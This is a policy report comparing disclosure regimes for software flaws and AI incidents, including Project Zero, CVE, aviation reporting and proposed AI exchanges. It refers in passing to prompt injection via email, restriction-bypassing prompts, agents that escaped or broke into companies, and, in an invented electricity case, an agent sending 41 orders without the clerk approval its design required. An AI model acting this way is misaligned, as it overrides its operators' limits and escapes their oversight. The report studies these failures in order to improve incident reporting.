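The researcher usually sets the deadline, so the maker can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has a *90+30 policy* that gives a maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch's release, so that users have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero normally publishes the details then.

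Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software and also currently allows 90 days. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027.

| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 90 days | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others |
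| Extra time if a patch is close | Up to 14 days | 14 days |
| Deadline if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days, plus up to 3 | 7 days, plus up to 7 |
| Usual wait between a patch and full details | 30 days | 30 days |

Both organisations shorten the deadline when attackers are already using a flaw. Secrecy does little good at that point, because some attackers know about the flaw and their potential victims don't.

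Google Project Zero (2019) reports extending its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors. The team also reports that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years of deadlines. This is Google's own account of a single company, and other things may have changed in those years, but it is consistent with deadlines giving makers a reason to act sooner.

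A deadline can also expire before anyone has patched the flaw. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and knew of patches for 629 of them (12%). Some of the reports were recent, so the share should rise. Shorter deadlines will still sometimes reveal a flaw that attackers can use. The best argument for them is that attackers have AI tools too, so a flaw that Claude can find may not stay secret for 90 days.

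Anthropic publishes a hash for each flaw before it reveals the details. A hash is a code calculated from a text, and changing even one letter would produce a different code, so readers can check later that Anthropic has not rewritten its account. An AI developer could likewise publish a hash of an unredacted incident report on the day it files the report. Anyone who later saw the report could check that it had not been edited, but not that it was true or complete.

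The procedure depends on an outsider knowing about the flaw. Google can publish on day 90 because it found the flaw itself. When an AI agent misbehaves, the developer and its customer may be the only ones with the logs, so a regulator would have to set the deadline and hold the report.

### Users need the version number most

The CVE Program gives each publicly known software flaw an identification number and a record in a public catalogue. The program's *CVE JSON record format* requires each record to name the affected product and versions. A hospital's IT staff can compare the record with a list of their installed software to see whether they need the patch, without knowing how the attack works.

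The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* require the organisations that issue CVE numbers, many of them software makers, to publish the record within 72 hours of disclosing the flaw. Makers must also post information about their flaws where anyone can read it without logging in, and they may offer further detail under tighter restrictions. Access is therefore tiered, with the version number available to everyone.

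EU law is taking a similar approach. Once a security update for a flaw is available, the Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced by Prighter, requires manufacturers to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and enough information for users to identify the affected product. Most of the Act's product rules apply from December 2027, but companies have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Those reports go to national cybersecurity teams. The European Commission says a team may delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries only in exceptional cases and for justified security reasons.

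In the Post's lawsuit, the court let NHTSA withhold which software version was running in each Tesla crash. Makers of operating systems and web browsers also have competitors, yet they routinely publish which versions of their products have which flaws. The comparison is imperfect, because a rival would learn less about a product's performance from a list of flaws than from a list of crashes. But it shows that an industry can survive when its companies publish flaws by version.

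Google now releases some information even earlier. In a trial that began in July 2025, it publishes the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but holds back the technical details (Willis, 2025).

In the invented electricity case, a similar notice could appear by 21 May, saying that Calder 3's developer had reported an incident on 14 May and that details would follow by 12 August. Other suppliers would know that something was wrong but not what to switch off. The notice would be much more useful if it named release 3.2.1 and said that the agent could act after a failed approval. Neither detail would help an attacker much, since nobody had tricked the agent.

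### Flaws that have no patch or affect several models

Software makers can repair most flaws with a small change to the code. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For example, developers can make it harder for hidden instructions in an email to mislead an agent, but they can't guarantee the agent will ignore them. The paper adds that ordinary computing has a few such cases, including the Spectre processor flaw and the inherently insecure protocol that directs traffic between internet networks.

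A regulator that waited for a complete repair might keep a report of this kind of failure secret forever. A fixed deadline avoids that, and users can often protect themselves without a repair. The electricity supplier, for example, withdrew the agent's permission to send orders, which would have worked even if nobody ever learned why the model behaved as it did. A public notice could recommend the same step to others.

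The other difference is that one weakness may affect models from several companies. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. They found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to warn every company must fill in a different form for each.

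Naming only one version could therefore mislead. If a notice says that release 3.2.1 has a weakness, customers of a rival model may assume it is safe even though nobody has tested it. The CVE rules could make this worse, because they recommend separate numbers for products that have similar flaws but don't share the faulty code. The notice should list the other models that have been tested.

A version number may also not give the developer enough information. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, version, user's location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or inside another company's product. Most of the 12 systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open-ended box.

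The team's own form, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. It does not store the reports centrally, which avoids creating an archive for attackers to steal. FLARE-AI does not publish reports either, so whether a report becomes public depends on who receives it. Nine of the 12 existing systems allow some form of public disclosure, and only three let the reporter remain anonymous.

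The CVE catalogue will not cover every AI failure. Its rules forbid refusing a number just because a product uses AI. But under the same rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" protection should not normally count as a flaw, which could exclude many prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. Products that were never available to the public should not receive numbers either, so the catalogue would not include a weakness in a developer's internal model.

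Most companies have not written separate rules for such cases. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 82% of the AI vendors in its sample had no disclosure policy specific to AI. Some may reasonably think their existing policy is enough, at least for AI flaws that leak data in the way an ordinary security flaw would.

### Should the public get categories or a written account?

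Researchers can describe a software flaw in a line or two, but an incident with an agent may involve dozens of steps. Pustozerova and colleagues list what investigators would need after an attack on an agent, including its messages and reasoning, the data it read and changed, every tool it used, and the chain of people or agents that gave it the task. They also want separate descriptions of the autonomy its design allowed and the autonomy it exercised. In the electricity case, the stated design required a clerk's approval for every order, but the agent sent 41 without it.

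They distinguish between what a company should log and what it should disclose. In standardised reports, categories would replace the narrative text, and each would be broad enough to contain many reports. This protects privacy only if there are enough reports to fill the categories. Suppose a regulator sorts 600 reports a year by 20 industries, 10 types of failure and 12 months:

20 × 10 × 12 = 2,400 combinations

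Combinations would outnumber reports four to one, and many reports would be easy to identify because no other report shared their combination. Removing the month would leave 200 combinations with an average of three reports each, but readers could no longer see whether a problem was getting worse.

Publishing only totals has a weakness too. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could file false reports to work out what a competitor had filed. If the regulator published a category's total losses once it contained five reports, a rival could file four false ones and subtract their losses from the total. Attackers might also cause an incident at a company that must report, hoping the report would reveal its secrets. A regulator could deal with false reports by checking who files them, but it could guard against deliberate incidents only by reading narratives before publishing them.

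These are good reasons to be careful with raw logs, but they don't justify leaving out the narrative. When events were reduced to categories, readers couldn't see the suicidal behaviour in Study 329 or the remote drivers in Tesla's crash reports. Aviation has published people's written accounts for half a century while protecting their identities.

### How NASA removes the names

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

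The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports with FAA funding. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

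In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using it. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message, and Accascina flew into the edge of restricted airspace, believing the controller had given permission. Nothing else happened, but the same misunderstanding could have caused a collision on a busier day.

NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name and remove the names of people and companies, and any other identifying details, from the record. The public database gives the month instead of the date and often replaces the airport with a code. It keeps the type of aircraft, the stage of the flight, the weather and the reporter's narrative. According to the newsletter TinyFish, the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

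Reporters also get limited immunity. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and sent a report within 10 days, the FAA can still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it does not apply to pilots the FAA has found to have broken a rule in the previous five years. The FAA also promises not to use the reports themselves as evidence against anyone, except for crimes and accidents.

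As with the FDA's device reports, NASA does not verify most of what it publishes, and the number of reports cannot show how often something goes wrong.

Supporters of confidential AI reporting often cite this system, but it withholds the identities of people and airlines, not the type of aircraft. Anyone who reads a report about a confusing warning light in a Boeing 737 knows that Boeing made the aircraft. An equivalent system for AI incidents would remove the names of the clerk, the engineer and perhaps the electricity supplier, and publish the model version and the narrative. California's law does almost the reverse, because the public will probably learn neither the model version nor the developer.

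### Accident investigations and the EU's aviation law

Aviation is much more open once an accident has happened. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates serious accidents in the United States. It publishes a report on what happened and the probable cause, along with much of the evidence. It is not allowed to release cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

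Congress dealt with legal liability by barring the board's report as evidence in lawsuits for damages, rather than by making it secret. Lawyers can still use the facts that the board's investigators collected. An AI law could copy this rule. The regulator would publish its conclusion about the system prompt, and the injured patient's lawyer would have access to the same facts but would have to prove the cause independently. That would be fairer to the patient than hiding the cause, because the lawyer would at least know what to look for.

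EU Regulation 376/2014 covers any event that endangers or could endanger an aircraft, from a near miss to an accident. Pilots, controllers and engineers must report certain events within 72 hours and may report others. Employers and authorities may not punish staff for honest mistakes revealed in a report, but the protection does not cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the regulation as evidence that the law can require people to report and still protect them.

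| | NASA's system | US accident investigation | EU Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals who choose to | Aircraft operators must notify the board | Staff and companies, some of whom must |
| What the public sees | Edited narratives | The full report and much of the evidence | Mainly totals and yearly reviews |
| What stays secret | Names, exact dates and often places | Voice recordings | Names and most individual reports |
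| Protection | Limited immunity from penalties | Limits on using the report in court | No punishment for honest mistakes |

The EU system is less open than NASA's. Companies and authorities with a safety interest can request information from the central database, but the regulation limits access more strictly than the general EU law that researchers used to obtain drug trial reports. EU and American pilots get similar protection even though only the Americans' accounts are likely to reach the public, so protecting reporters does not require hiding what they report.

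### Does publicity discourage reporting?

Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues collect several versions of the argument that confidentiality encourages companies to report incidents. One is that a company that shares an incident bears all the embarrassment, while everyone else gets most of the benefit. Another is that reports of near misses should be voluntary and confidential and should earn some immunity. Both are plausible, but they are arguments rather than measurements of how confidentiality affects reporting.

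In 2001 Denmark changed its law to protect air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Reports to Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law ended most punishment, exempted the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and made it an offence not to report. The increase shows that these changes worked as a package, but it doesn't show that secrecy was the part that mattered. NASA's published narratives suggest that removing names may be enough to encourage reporting.

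The evidence on organisations is mostly opinion. *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman, Annas and colleagues, 2005) surveyed the leaders of 203 American hospitals about compulsory reporting to state governments.

| Hospital leaders' views | Share |
|---|---|
| A compulsory, non-confidential system would discourage staff from reporting within the hospital | 69% |
| It would encourage lawsuits | 79% |
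| It would have no effect on patient safety or make it worse | 73% |

These leaders had an interest in confidentiality, and the survey asked what they expected, not how many reports their hospitals filed. In states that already published hospitals' names, 22% of leaders were willing to release their own hospital's name, compared with 4% to 6% elsewhere. Perhaps experience with publication made leaders less afraid of it, though hospitals in those states may have been more open to begin with.

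The worry about staff is the strongest part of the hospitals' case. A hospital can't report an error that a nurse has hidden from it, and an AI developer can't report a mistake that an engineer has corrected without telling anyone. But a law could protect employees from punishment and keep their names out of the public report without hiding the name of the hospital or developer.

Companies that must report incidents are in a different position from a pilot who chooses to. Device manufacturers send the FDA large numbers of malfunction reports, and Waymo files crash narratives, even though these are published. Nobody knows how many more reports a confidential system would have received, and many of the device reports were late. Still, these cases make it hard to argue that compulsory reporting collapses when the reports are public.

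Confidentiality does not guarantee reports either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent AI incidents from researchers, developers, companies that AI agents had broken into, and government evaluators. California keeps its reports completely confidential, yet its officials said the best-known incident of 2026 fell below the reporting threshold. Widening the definition of a reportable incident would probably bring in more reports than stricter confidentiality would.

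### An AI exchange modelled on aviation

On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), citing NASA's system as an example. The foundation supports open-source software, and contributors from companies including Cisco, Nvidia and Hugging Face wrote the draft. Members would report security incidents and near misses confidentially, and the exchange would turn these reports into tests and advice that others could use.

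The draft sets a timetable, which TinyFish summarises:

| When | What the member does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Tells the affected organisation |
| Within 72 hours | Tells customers whose data may be exposed |
| Within four business days | Sends the exchange a confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publishes preliminary findings |
| Within 90 days | Reports on the progress of repairs |

The plan is more open than its confidential reports might suggest, because the public would hear something within a month. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 30-day publication is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A cautious lawyer could cite legal constraints to delay almost any publication, unless someone outside the company can overrule the decision. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance behind the plan, even though their models had caused the incidents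 that drew attention to the problem.

SAFE also lacks two of the features that make NASA's system work. Member organisations would run it, with governments as "non-controlling observers", whereas NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in the reports. And SAFE offers no immunity. Under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a company's confidential report could end up in a lawsuit.

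Immunity for companies would be hard to defend. A reader who commented on Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers would offer it to AI developers after a summer in which AI agents escaped. The reader added that air traffic controllers can see when an aircraft is in the wrong place, even if nobody reports it, while an AI regulator often depends on the developer to disclose an incident. Forgiving a pilot's honest mistake does the public little harm, but forgiving a developer could leave injured people without compensation.

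Accascina would keep the reports confidential and make the lessons public, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. A company could correct errors and point out specific dangers but would not alone decide what was safe to publish. This is close to the EMA's approach to redaction. But "lessons" could mean anything from a detailed account to a vague warning. NASA avoids that problem by publishing the edited narratives.

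Individual AI workers have fewer options than pilots. In September 2026, New York opened a website where they can report unsafe conduct confidentially to the state attorney general (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). That may suit someone who wants to report an employer, but an engineer who had made the mistake personally would have more reason to hesitate, because the attorney general, unlike NASA, enforces the law.

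Governments have begun to plan other channels. After Anthropic revealed its models' unintended actions in October, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Later that month, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot scheme for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses between countries. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that the scheme would start with common categories and secure reporting, but had no timetable. Common categories would help countries compare incidents, but a scheme that shared only categories would leave out the narratives that make NASA's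 database useful to pilots.
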